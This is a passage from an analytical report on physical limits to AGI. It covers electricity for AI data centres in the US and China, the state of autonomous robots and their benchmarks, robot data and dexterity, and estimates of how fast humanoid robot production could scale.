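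|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 33 | 1.0 | 33 GW |
| 2027 | 83 | 0.71 | 59 GW |
| 2028 | 206 | 0.51 | 105 GW |

The first row roughly agrees with companies' spending. Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts worldwide investment in data centres at almost $1 trillion this year, including about $670 billion by the largest American technology companies. At $27 billion per gigawatt, $1 trillion would pay for 37 GW, but the comparison is approximate because some of that money is for later years.

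The three years together come to almost 200 GW. Retiring old chips would free up to 30 GW of that, but the rest is more than twice what the IEA's projection implies for all AI by 2030. So either energy companies will have to build much faster than the IEA expects, or developers will be unable to use all the chips, or chip sales will slow down first because of memory, money or a lack of factories. If chip makers solve their own problems, electricity is likely to become the tighter limit in 2027 or 2028.

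The *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio and colleagues is more optimistic, and expects that neither energy nor chips will stop compute from growing before the end of the decade. It judges that American efforts to build power plants and connect data centres across regions will probably be enough to power training runs of around 10 GW. The 2025 edition reached a similar conclusion about energy, but it expected the largest runs in 2030 to need only 1 to 5 GW. The 2026 edition uses EPRI and Epoch AI's range of 4 to 16 GW.

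Ten gigawatts would be enough for the middle of that range but not the top. The verdict is also about the largest training runs, and is much weaker evidence on whether there will be enough electricity for experiments and for millions of running copies, which account for most of the growth in the table.

### China has the power but not the chips

China, by contrast, has plenty of electricity for AI. Rui Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, toured the country's AI centres in 2025 and found that people there treated electricity as a "solved problem", according to Fortune (2025). That is one visitor's impression, but national figures support it. Epoch AI calculates that 30 GW of AI data centres would use about 2.5 per cent of China's electricity, 5 per cent of America's and 90 per cent of Britain's.

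China's supply is also growing much faster. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* forecasts that demand will rise in 2026 by 5.5 per cent in China and close to 2 per cent in the United States. China's average supply is about 1,200 GW and America's is about 500 GW, so those increases would be about 66 GW and 10 GW. China's increase alone would be more than twice the power that all the world's AI data centres could draw at the end of 2025. China also has direct-current lines that can carry over 10 GW across the country.

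China's plentiful electricity has not put it ahead in computing power, because it lacks the chips. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had only 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. Chinese companies have enough electricity to use less efficient chips, but they still have to make or buy enough of them. If Chinese factories catch up in chipmaking, or the United States relaxes its export controls, developers in China could expand without facing the queues that delay American sites.

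## What can robots do, and what holds them back?

If AGI has to do physical work, it needs autonomous robots as well as chips and electricity. These robots sense their surroundings and choose their own movements, whereas a typical factory robot only repeats programmed ones.

### What robots could do in early 2026

In *Where Autonomy Works*, written for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) graded autonomous robots on 14 tasks. They chose tasks that matter economically, require skills that are useful elsewhere, and have had enough attempts to judge. For each task, they assessed the best-performing robot, whatever its shape, on reliability, speed, cost and ability to handle new objects and places.

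Their lowest grade, "early research stage", means robots have managed only fragments of the task. "Significant limits in lab" means they have shown individual skills under severe constraints, and "validated in lab" means they have shown most of the skills with reasonable reliability in controlled settings. "Pilot deployment" is real use in a limited area or role, and "production deployment" is commercial use with proven economic value.

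| Task | Grade | Best evidence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | Production deployment | Over 99% success, according to interviews with roboticists | Close to human |
| Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | Validated in lab | About 95% over one hour | A quarter of human speed |
| Folding basic laundry | Validated in lab | 95% on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans | A fifth of human speed for towels, a tenth or less for jeans |
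| Connecting cables inside a PC | Significant limits in lab | 100% on four rigid connectors in the open; nobody has tried the full task | 27 seconds per connector |
| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research stage | One robot positions one type of plank while a person does the screwing | Not reported |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research stage | Single dishes, often with ingredients that a person has cut | 40% of human speed for a sandwich |

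Robots were already in real use for all three navigation tasks on the full list: delivering food, carrying people around buildings and inspecting things under water. Of the 11 tasks that involve handling objects, they were in real use only for warehouse picking. Rivière and Denain explain that a robot can be ten centimetres off when crossing a room, but not when reaching for a glass.

Robots can pick goods in warehouses because companies can design the building around them. Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that moves goods in and out of storage compartments, can handle both books and bags of sweets, and it calls a person when it gets stuck. It works in an area closed to people and can hardly move from its spot.

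The laundry result also looks better for uniform items. DYNA Robotics' machines folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial customers in three months, and 99 per cent passed a quality check. In an earlier test, one folded about 850 napkins in 24 hours without help, supposedly at 60 per cent of human speed. (That is one napkin every 100 seconds, so either the fold was elaborate or the comparison was generous.)

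Slow robots can still be useful. A robot that works at a quarter of human speed for 20 hours a day does five hours of human work. People may not mind if a home robot takes all afternoon to do the laundry.

### What newer tests have found

In November 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had nine general-purpose AI models control a simulated humanoid robot with three-fingered hands. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that all nine got full marks for steering it through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. None got any laundry into the washing machine, and they racked a total of five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. Every time a model got a box onto a shelf, the robot had squeezed the box between its palms instead of gripping it.

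General-purpose models have done better with simulated robot arms. According to unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 74.8 per cent of attempts at RoboLab-120, Nvidia's set of simulated handling tasks, without fine-tuning on robot data. The best specialised robot model on the public leaderboard scored 51.0 per cent, though Nvidia did not test the two models side by side.

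Each of Astra's successes cost about $36 in computing. A simpler way of using it cost $2 per success and succeeded 66.3 per cent of the time, but each decision took almost 19 seconds on average, compared with milliseconds for specialised models. That delay is too long for a robot to catch a cup as it tips over. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* quotes researchers who doubt that such large models will replace small ones that run on the robot itself.

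OpenAI is betting that they will do much of the work. It has merged its robotics team into its main research and product groups, and it aims to show its own humanoid in 2027.

The average scores don't show what each kind of model is good at. On RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks from a group of universities, Astra did well at arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number, but badly at precise movements such as putting tubes in a rack, according to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*. The specialised models had the opposite strengths. By December, the top score on the main simulation leaderboard was still only 36.05, according to 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026).

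Better control software can greatly improve a robot's performance even without a better model. The independent tester Robocurve had Astra stand three bottles upright with real robot arms. Astra succeeded in five of ten attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes. When Robocurve let it adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once, Astra succeeded in all ten attempts, with a median time of four minutes. The computing cost fell from $164 to $13 per attempt.

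### How a robot foundation model produces movement

Most of the specialised systems are robot foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular jobs. The most common type is the vision-language-action model, which Anthropic describes as mapping camera images and an instruction directly to a robot arm's motions.

One example is π0.7, which the American company Physical Intelligence introduced in April 2026. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* describes its two main parts. A language model with 4 billion parameters takes in images and an instruction such as "fold the T-shirt", and identifies what is in the scene and what the instruction requires. A smaller network with 860 million parameters, the "action expert", turns the result into motor movements. After the robot moves, the cameras take new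 pictures and the cycle repeats. Another model can generate an image of how the scene should look after the next stage of the job, which gives the robot a target.

The model learns mainly from demonstrations. A person steers the robot by remote control through the same short task, often hundreds of times, while a computer records the images and the position of every joint. Training then adjusts the model until the robot's movements resemble those in the recordings. Physical Intelligence also labels each recording by speed and quality, so π0.7 can learn from slow or failed attempts.

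Robots need demonstrations because movements are hard to teach in words. Physical Intelligence compares the problem to explaining to someone how to play the violin. Words help a robot even less than they help a violin pupil, because a robot that has never learned to pick anything up cannot follow an instruction to pick up a knife.

Broad training seems to help robots. The Toyota Research Institute compared an adapted foundation model with models trained for a single task, in 1,800 real attempts and 47,000 simulated ones. The foundation model did as well or better on nearly every task. Rivière and Denain point out that every leading company working on the hardest tasks now starts from a foundation model.

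### Why transfer is the main weakness

Transfer is a robot's ability to handle objects, places and tasks it wasn't trained on. Rivière and Denain call it the main bottleneck, because most demonstrations show a robot doing one task in a setting it has practised in. For example, Physical Intelligence's robot can unlock a door with a key, but it lines the key up without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it learned to open that particular lock.

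Some kinds of transfer are easier than others. Physical Intelligence trained an earlier model, π0.5, on data from about 104 homes. It could tidy bedrooms in unfamiliar homes almost as well as a model trained in those rooms, though it often needed more than one try. A later version folded 50 unfamiliar items of clothing in a new home. But nobody has tested whether a robot that can load an empty dishwasher can also load one that is nearly full.

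Skills can also move between robots. π0.7 folded T-shirts with an industrial arm in 80 per cent of attempts, although the company had no folding data for that arm. Experienced human operators did about as well on their first try with the arm.

Robots do worse on unfamiliar tasks. When Physical Intelligence tested its π0.7 model on cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, the robot succeeded 5 per cent of the time by itself and 95 per cent with step-by-step guidance from a person, according to Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026). So the robot could make the movements but usually could not work out which ones to make. The Decoder found that the task was not entirely new, since the training data included a robot arm opening an air fryer and putting a bottle in it. Physical Intelligence concedes that the dataset is so large that it is hard to tell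 which tasks are truly new.

Skild AI makes the bolder claim that its S1 model can learn a new task from a single video with no further training, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Skild AI utilise l'IA physique de NVIDIA pour apprendre de nouvelles tâches* (2026). Outsiders have not yet tested this systematically. The way companies sell their models suggests that transfer remains limited. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) invited customers to upload data from their own robots and fine-tune a model for each application.

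Combining the two kinds of model might solve part of the problem, if the general-purpose models can supply the understanding and the specialised ones the movements. Anthropic has tried this by having language models supervise a vision-language-action model. The strongest supervisors helped on tasks that the robot model could not do alone, but supervision made results slightly worse on tasks it could already do, even with the best supervisors.

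### Small error rates add up

Long tasks demand much greater reliability than short ones. Suppose cleaning a kitchen takes 20 steps, the robot succeeds at each with a probability of 95 per cent, and any failure ruins the job. It will finish with a probability of

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36, or 36 per cent.

To finish nine times out of ten, it would have to succeed at each step 99.5 per cent of the time.

A second try makes a big difference. If the robot notices every failure and can repeat the step once, its success rate per step rises to 99.75 per cent and its chance of finishing to 95 per cent. If half the failures are beyond repair, its chance of finishing is only 59 per cent. This is one reason why cooking is so hard, since some mistakes, such as overcooking an egg, can't be undone. In a separate experiment, Artificial Analysis gave its nine models a breakable dish and told them it was fragile, and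 seven broke it at least once.

Even simple jobs need high reliability if the robot repeats them all day. At 500 items an hour, a robot that succeeds 99 per cent of the time needs help five times an hour. At 99.9 per cent, it needs help once every two hours, so one person can look after many robots.

Most tests are too small to tell such robots apart. Tests on real robots usually involve 25 attempts or fewer, according to *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026). If a robot succeeds 23 times out of 25, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 74 to 99 per cent. In a 20-step task with no second tries, a robot that succeeds at each step 74 per cent of the time would almost never finish, while one that succeeds 99 per cent of the time would finish four times out of five. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* shows that even with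 70 attempts and a 90 per cent success rate, the range is still 80.5 to 95.9 per cent.

### The shortage of robot data

Robots have no equivalent of the internet's text to learn from, because a useful recording has to pair video with the commands that moved the robot's motors.

The roboticist Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, puts the shortage at 100,000 years. As Goldberg (2025) explains in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap*, this is roughly how long a person would need to read or view all the text and images behind a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset that anyone had reported by August 2025 contained about one year of recordings. Goldberg remarks that at this rate a general-purpose robot is 100,000 years away, but the rate depends on how many robots are recording. If 10,000 robots recorded for 20 hours a day, they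 would add

10,000 × (20 / 24) ≈ 8,300 years of data each year.

They would reach 100,000 years in 12 years, and 100,000 robots would do it in about 14 months.

The target is doubtful, because nobody has shown that robots need as many hours of data as language models do. Counting hours can also overstate how much a robot learns. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages. That is about one package for every seven seconds of data, and nearly all of the data covers the same task. Ten thousand such machines would record enough hours to fill the gap, but their data would teach a robot very little about cooking.

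### Where more data could come from

**Remote operation** gives the most directly useful recordings, but it takes a lot of labour. Google DeepMind used 2,000 demonstrations to teach a robot to lace a neatly laid out shoe. The robot succeeded 70 per cent of the time, but only 40 per cent on a messier version taught with 3,000 demonstrations.

If people steered all 10,000 robots in the example for 20 hours a day, they would work 73 million hours a year. At $20 an hour, that is about $1.5 billion, roughly a sixth of what OpenAI was projected to spend on computing for R&D in 2025. A large AI company could afford this if it were confident the plan would work.

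**Simulation** is much cheaper, and it works well for walking and flying. Skild AI, which trains its models on huge numbers of simulated robots with different bodies, has shown robots that keep moving with jammed motors or missing limbs. Simulation works less well for handling objects. Goldberg says friction and tiny changes of shape are very hard to model, and an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it.

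**Video of people** is plentiful, and YouTube alone holds about 35,000 years of video. But video does not show how hard people grip objects, and Goldberg does not expect researchers to be able to recover precise finger movements from flat images soon. Several companies are trying to avoid that problem by starting with a model that has learned from video to predict what will happen next. They then use a much smaller amount of robot data to teach it which movements produce the predicted result.

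mimic robotics says this approach has cut the robot data needed for a new task from 30 hours or more to as little as 30 minutes, depending on the task, and Audi has been testing its system. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) describes a similar model that set a record on RoboLab-120 in September. Runway, a company known for generating video, has followed with Praxis-1, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Runway présente Praxis-1, un modèle du monde et d'action pour la robotique* (2026). Most of the evidence comes from the developers. But if a 60-fold saving held for most tasks, it would matter more than any likely increase in the number of people steering robots.

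**Learning from deployment** is Goldberg's preferred answer. Robots do paid work, record what happens, improve, and then move on to neighbouring tasks, as Ambi's did when they went from sorting packages to stacking them. Dexterity (2026), which makes robots that load lorries, says its software draws on more than 100 million autonomous actions in customers' warehouses. But a robot can't collect data this way until it is good enough for somebody to employ. Goldberg recommends combining learned models with conventional engineering so that robots reach that standard sooner. He has a stake in this advice because Ambi sells robots built this way, but the 100 million packages they have handled are better evidence than a demonstration video.

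### Can robots become dexterous without touch?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks most of this data is the wrong kind. In September 2025, he argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that companies such as Tesla and Figure would fail to teach humanoids human-level dexterity by showing them videos of people at work.

His argument starts from AI's earlier successes. Speech recognition, image recognition and language models all learned from huge datasets, but in each case engineers first put the raw signal into a suitable form. For speech, they split sound into frequency bands, using techniques that telephone engineers had developed to make speech understandable over a wire. Nobody has an equivalent for touch, or an established way to record, store or play it back, so developers cannot collect the data.

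Brooks then argues that people depend on touch for skilled work. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, with around 1,000 in each fingertip. In an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled, dropped matches and took four times as long. Brooks concludes that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away.

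The most damaging reply came from Benjie Holson, a colleague whose criticisms of vision-only training Brooks had quoted with approval. Holson had proposed a "Robot Olympics" of everyday tasks, such as turning a key and spreading peanut butter, that he thought would be too hard for robots with simple grippers and no sense of touch. Within months, Physical Intelligence's robots did several of these tasks using only cameras. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, Holson admits that he "wildly underestimated what’s possible with vision-only and simple manipulators".

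These results refute the claim that such tasks require a sense of touch, but they do not show that robots are as dexterous as people. The robots succeeded about 52 per cent of the time on average, and the one with the key took five times as long as a person. Other precise work has gone better. CATL, the Chinese battery maker, says its humanoids plug connectors on flexible cables into battery packs with 99 per cent reliability at human speed, though in a factory where they handle the same connectors all day.

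Readers of Brooks's essay also pointed to a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires, and that she could not find an object in a bag by feel. Readers also suggested that robots could use other sensors instead. Brooks did not dispute this, because he is criticizing training that uses only ordinary cameras.

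The match experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. The woman had only ever practised with touch, whereas a robot can learn without it from the start, and she still lit the match. Touch may therefore affect how quickly and reliably a robot works more than whether it can do a task at all, except where its cameras cannot see. Much work falls under that exception, including plumbing, wiring and dressing a patient. Amazon's decision to give Vulcan force sensors is also some evidence that touch matters, because Vulcan is among the few robots that handle varied objects commercially.

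Brooks co-founded a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors' money, while his opponents have billions at stake on the other side. His conclusion is also narrower than his title might suggest to readers interested in AGI, because he expects plenty of robots within 15 years, with wheels, grippers and extra sensors instead of legs and fingers. Machines do not need a human shape to do physical work, although people would have to reorganise much of that work to suit other shapes.

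### Hands, batteries and safety

Better software would still have to run on existing hardware. Most industrial robots grip with two parallel fingers, a design from the 1960s, or with suction cups. According to Brooks, nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industrial use. Remote operators also struggle to control more than the opening and closing of a hand, so better fingers would not guarantee good demonstrations of how to use them.

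Batteries limit how long mobile robots can work. The best four-legged robots run for about two hours, while wheeled ones last 10 to 20 hours but have trouble on slopes and rough ground. If a legged robot charges for one hour after every two hours of work, an owner needs three robots to keep two working. Swapping batteries would largely eliminate this downtime, and a robot arm fixed in place can stay plugged in.

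Safety may be a bigger obstacle for humanoids. They keep their balance with powerful motors, and when one falls, its metal legs can swing out and hit someone. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-sized walking robot. Small humanoids seem harmless, but a robot twice as large in every dimension has eight times the mass and falls from twice the height, so its fall releases about 16 times as much energy.

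Agility Robotics, which makes the walking robot Digit, replied that factories already keep robots and people apart and can do the same with humanoids. It conservatively estimated that a robot able to leave its enclosure safely in an industrial setting was 24 months away. Brooks advised against counting on that timeline. Enclosures would not work in a care home, where a robot has to support people physically.

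### How fast are robots improving?

Nobody has measured the overall rate of progress in robotics. Kai Williams, who writes Understanding Robots, points out that the field has nothing like METR's time horizon, which tracks the length of tasks that AI models can complete. Tests on real robots are slow because somebody has to reset the scene after each attempt. One company needed a day and a half to run 160 trials on six robots. Companies also tune their robots for particular tasks, so success at one task is weak evidence that a robot can do another. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, a robot ran the 100 metres faster than any human has, but the robots couldn't stop at the end and hit a barrier, and one caught fire.

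Independent testers almost never evaluate the strongest American models. Volunteers run some of the comparisons on another leaderboard, RoboArena. It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that teams often failed to finish their assigned evaluations.

Scores from different robot tests cannot be combined to show a trend. Stanford's AI Index found that robots fail about 88 per cent of household tasks (Ticong, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*), but DYNA's robot folded napkins successfully 99.4 per cent of the time. In April 2026, the best of four freely available models moved objects from place to place at 5 per cent of human output and needed help about every four minutes (Arkhangelsky, 2026, *Nebius Build Berlin*). Amazon's robots were doing similar work at close to human speed.

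A few comparisons do use the same test for each model. On Artificial Analysis's simulated humanoid, GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1 out of 100 and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 71.0. That is a large gain in under three months, since OpenAI released the first model in September 2026 and the second by late November. But two scores are too few to establish a trend, the scoring gives partial credit, and the better model still could not load the washing machine.

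Speed has improved too. Researchers at Georgia Tech got real robots to perform learned tasks up to 3.2 times as fast as the people who demonstrated them (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI system helps robots perform learned tasks up to 3.2 times faster*). This removes one limit of learning from demonstrations, but it does not help robots apply what they learn to new situations.

With no trend to extrapolate, forecasters rely on comparisons with other technologies. In Understanding Robots' *Let's learn about robots together*, Williams notes that self-driving cars took 15 years to go from promising demonstrations to moderate-scale use, and says he would not be surprised if robots took as long. If the laundry-folding robots of 2025 were at the promising-demonstration stage, they would reach moderate-scale use around 2040. Robots have much better AI than the early self-driving cars had, and mistakes such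 as dropping a towel are far less dangerous than a car crash. But a household robot would have to do thousands of different things with its hands, while a car only has to steer, accelerate and brake on roads that look much alike.

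## How fast could capable robots be built in large numbers?

Suppose engineers make robots skilled and reliable enough to do most manual jobs. A company could copy the software to a million robots in a day, but somebody would have to build the robots first.

### How many humanoids manufacturers make now

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives the same figure. The research firm Omdia counted about 13,000, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026). The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* reports that the International Federation of Robotics, an industry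 body, found only about 7,000, but that count leaves out consumer and military robots.

Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoid robots shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and 38,000 in the first nine months, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). In August, Counterpoint forecast more than 50,000 for the whole year, about three times the 2025 figure. At that rate, shipments would double about every seven months.

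Denain and Rivière found a doubling time of six months for 2022 to 2025, but they don't trust the trend because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers want humanoids for research or publicity. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) similarly reports that over 60 per cent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research or the collection of training data. Another firm's count, reported in WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026), puts "industrial and commercial" uses above 70 per cent. The two counts may not conflict, since a robot that greets visitors at a theme park could be classed as either entertainment or commercial.

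Other kinds of robot are far more common. In 2025, manufacturers made about 81,000 four-legged robots, 570,000 robotic arms and 33 million wheeled robots, most of them vacuum cleaners. Factories already operate 5 million industrial robots, according to IFR's *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026). Better software might let some of these robots do more work, but most of the arms are fixed in place.

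### What wars have done to production

Demand for robots would jump if they could replace manual workers cheaply. Denain and Rivière looked for past emergencies that forced manufacturers to expand, and compared yearly growth in output before and after.

| Product | Growth per year before | Growth per year after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.2 |
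| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | None | 4.65-fold | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 1.2 |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | None | 1.7-fold | 1.7 |

They take 1.4 to 2.2 as the range for the most comparable cases. They then imagine that the jump in demand comes at the end of 2027, when the world is making 200,000 humanoids a year and output is doubling every nine months, or growing 2.52-fold a year. After three years of faster growth, yearly output would be between

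200,000 × (2.52 × 1.4)³ ≈ 9 million and 200,000 × (2.52 × 2.2)³ ≈ 34 million.

Denain and Rivière give a range of 10 to 30 million. Their starting point looks reasonable so far. The rate in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to 64,000 humanoids a year, and doubling every nine months would bring it to about 230,000 by the end of 2027.

Robot production could grow faster or slower than production did in these precedents. Robots that replace manual workers might be worth far more than tanks, so investors would pay for faster expansion. But wartime governments could order a car company to stop making cars, and the United States still took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

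### Factories and workers

Tesla's Shanghai factory began trial production eight months after groundbreaking. Denain and Rivière think a robot factory would take six to nine months in China if money were not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing car plant takes six to ten months in the United States, which removes much of China's advantage.

Denain and Rivière base their estimate of the factory space needed on Agility Robotics' factory, which covers 70,000 square feet and has a target of 10,000 humanoids a year. They assume it will reach 60 per cent of that target, or about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, though it has been making only 150 to 500 robots a year. At that assumed rate, making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet (ten square kilometres), or roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building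 them would take about 40,000 workers, and running them another 40,000 to 120,000. Those are modest numbers for a large country, so the need for factories would mostly just delay the start of production.

### Why gearboxes set the limit

A small electric motor spins fast but with little turning force. To lift a limb, it needs a reducer, a precision gearbox that lowers the speed and increases the force. A humanoid has a reducer at each major joint, 20 to 40 in all depending on the design.

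Denain and Rivière divided the world's output of each part by the number that a fairly simple humanoid needs. It needs six planetary reducers, for joints such as the hips that carry a lot of weight, and four cycloidal ones, which are common in elbows:

3 million planetary reducers / 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

2 million cycloidal reducers / 4 = 500,000 humanoids a year.

This is about 30 times the 2025 output. The true limit is lower, because other machines also need reducers and this calculation allots the world's entire supply to humanoids.

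Reducer makers can expand production because reducers need tolerances of micrometres, a thousand times coarser than the nanometres of chipmaking, and no clean rooms. Chinese firms are already investing heavily and accepting lower margins than the established Japanese firms. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 without any jump in demand, enough for 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. If demand does jump, they think a 10-fold to 30-fold increase is plausible, enough for 5 to 15 million a year.

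The supply of other parts would have to grow too. Current supply is enough for 1.25 million humanoids a year in the case of torque sensors, 1.5 million for planetary roller screws and about 4.5 million for servo motors, though public data on these parts are poor and the real figures are probably higher. Cameras, batteries and bearings would not limit production.

Dexterous hands could make the shortage of reducers much worse. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators in each hand. If most manufacturers copied it, each robot might need three times as many reducers. The limit would then fall to about 170,000 robots a year at present output, and to between 1.7 and 5 million after the large expansion. Warehouses and light manufacturing may not need such hands, and better software has already let robots with simple grippers do precise work.

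Denain and Rivière consider both factories and parts, and conclude that by the end of 2030 the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Making more than 15 million a year would take unusual luck. These figures are lower than those based on wartime precedents because building factories would take up much of 2028.

### Todd's faster estimate

Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, thinks production could reach a billion robots a year within five years if car factories switched to making them, though he adds that it could take much longer. He starts with cost. A humanoid costs about $100,000 at a production of roughly 10,000 a year. In many industries, unit costs fall by a fairly steady percentage each time production doubles, and Todd assumes 20 per cent, as for solar energy. After ten doublings, production has grown 1,024-fold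 and the cost is

$100,000 × 0.8^10 ≈ $10,700.

The result is very sensitive to the assumed percentage, which Todd says runs from 5 to 40 per cent across industries.

| Fall in cost per doubling | Cost after ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 5% | $59,900 |
| 20% | $10,700 |
| 40% | $600 |

A $10,000 robot that worked day and night for three years would cost about 40 cents an hour. Todd doubles that for maintenance and adds 3 cents for electricity. Running the AI might cost $10 an hour at first, but if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, that would fall to about a cent after six years.

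By the same method, today's $100,000 robot would cost about $18 an hour, including the $10 for AI. That is below the wages of many workers in rich countries, but no one has yet shown that a humanoid can run day and night for three years.

To estimate how fast production could grow, Todd weighs the output of the car industry. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kilograms each. If half of that weight could become robots of 80 kilograms, the industry could make

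(90 million × 1,500 × 0.5) / 80 ≈ 840 million robots a year.

Todd expects much slower growth without car factories. If production doubled every year, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion a year would take 17 years.

### Kilograms, square feet and parts

Most of the gap between Todd's estimate and that of Denain and Rivière arises because Todd converts car production to robot production by weight, while Denain and Rivière use factory floor space. Todd's method implies that a factory could make about nine robots in place of each car. Denain and Rivière find that car factories make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot each year, only slightly more than their figure of 0.09 for humanoids. At those rates, the floor space that now produces 90 million cars would produce only about 80 million robots. The humanoid figure comes from Agility's factory, which is small and early, and a mature factory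 might make far more robots in the same space, but the tenfold difference shows how uncertain Todd's conversion is.

The supply of parts is an even bigger problem for Todd's estimate. One reader of his post objected that the factory is rarely the bottleneck. Car plants depend on networks of suppliers that took decades to grow, and a robot with many precise joints has more in common with a surgical robot than with a car. The reader expected the move from laboratory to mass production to take 20 years. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, made a similar complaint about the company's Optimus humanoid in July 2026. For a new electric car, Tesla could buy wheels and windscreens from existing suppliers, but for Optimus "there is no supply chain", according to a transcript from AllMind.

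Todd also expects AI to help, and guesses it could make expansion 2 to 10 times faster than in the past. Denain and Rivière deliberately leave this out and assume that ordinary engineers and managers are in charge. If AI were good enough to run robots in most manual jobs, it would probably be good at planning factories too, so their figures may be too low. Their evidence on parts is better than Todd's, because they checked the supply of each one.

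### Robots that build robots

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes what might happen if AI and robots could together expand industry without human labour. The paper, which Forethought presents as a rough research note, divides the process into three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers, so no new robots are needed. A worker might wear a camera and a microphone so that AI could advise on each task, and AI would also plan the work of the whole factory. Forethought guesses that better workers would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and former office workers taking up manual jobs would double it again, for a total increase of about tenfold.

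In the second stage, robots replace the human workers and make more robots. A network of factories would make the parts, the machines that make the parts, and so on, rather than any single robot copying itself. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which extremely small machines build things from tiny components. Forethought expects this to be faster because small things copy themselves faster, as bacteria do.

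For the second stage, Forethought estimates how long the number of robots would take to double. American manufacturing produces about half the value of its buildings and machines each year, so reproducing them would take about two years. Good management by AI might cut that to a year or less. A second method compares a robot's cost with its earnings. A robot that works three times as many hours as a person earning $40,000 a year, and is twice as productive per hour, does work worth $240,000 a year and pays back its $100,000 cost in five months. Since these earnings would also have to cover new factories, Forethought raises the estimate to about a year. Elsewhere in the same note, it gives the doubling time as "a few years".

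Growth would then speed up, because experience makes robots cheaper to build. Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubles. If it takes three doublings, and the first ones take a year each, going from 10 million robots to a billion (6.6 doublings) takes

(3 × 1) + (3 × 0.5) + (0.6 × 0.25) ≈ 4.7 years,

compared with 6.6 years without the speed-up. The first three doublings take up most of that time. If they took two years each, the total would be more than nine years.

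Robots that build robots would make little difference at first. In the wartime calculation, humanoid output doubles every five to seven months, faster than Forethought's initial rate, because manufacturers are converting existing factories and suppliers. Robot labour would matter more once there were none left to convert.

### Parts, sites and energy

The feedback works only if robots can make everything they need. Forethought acknowledges that one type of machine that improves slowly could hold back the rest.

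Finding sites would become a problem at the largest scale. At an annual output of 0.09 robots per square foot, making a billion robots a year would take about 1,000 square kilometres of factory floor, compared with about 10 for 10 million robots. Mines and parts suppliers would need additional land and permits.

Robots use little electricity compared with data centres. Todd puts Optimus's power draw at 300 watts, so 10 million such robots would draw 3 GW, a tenth of the capacity of the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025. A billion would draw 300 GW, more than half of America's average supply. These figures exclude the energy needed to make the robots and any computing done for them elsewhere.

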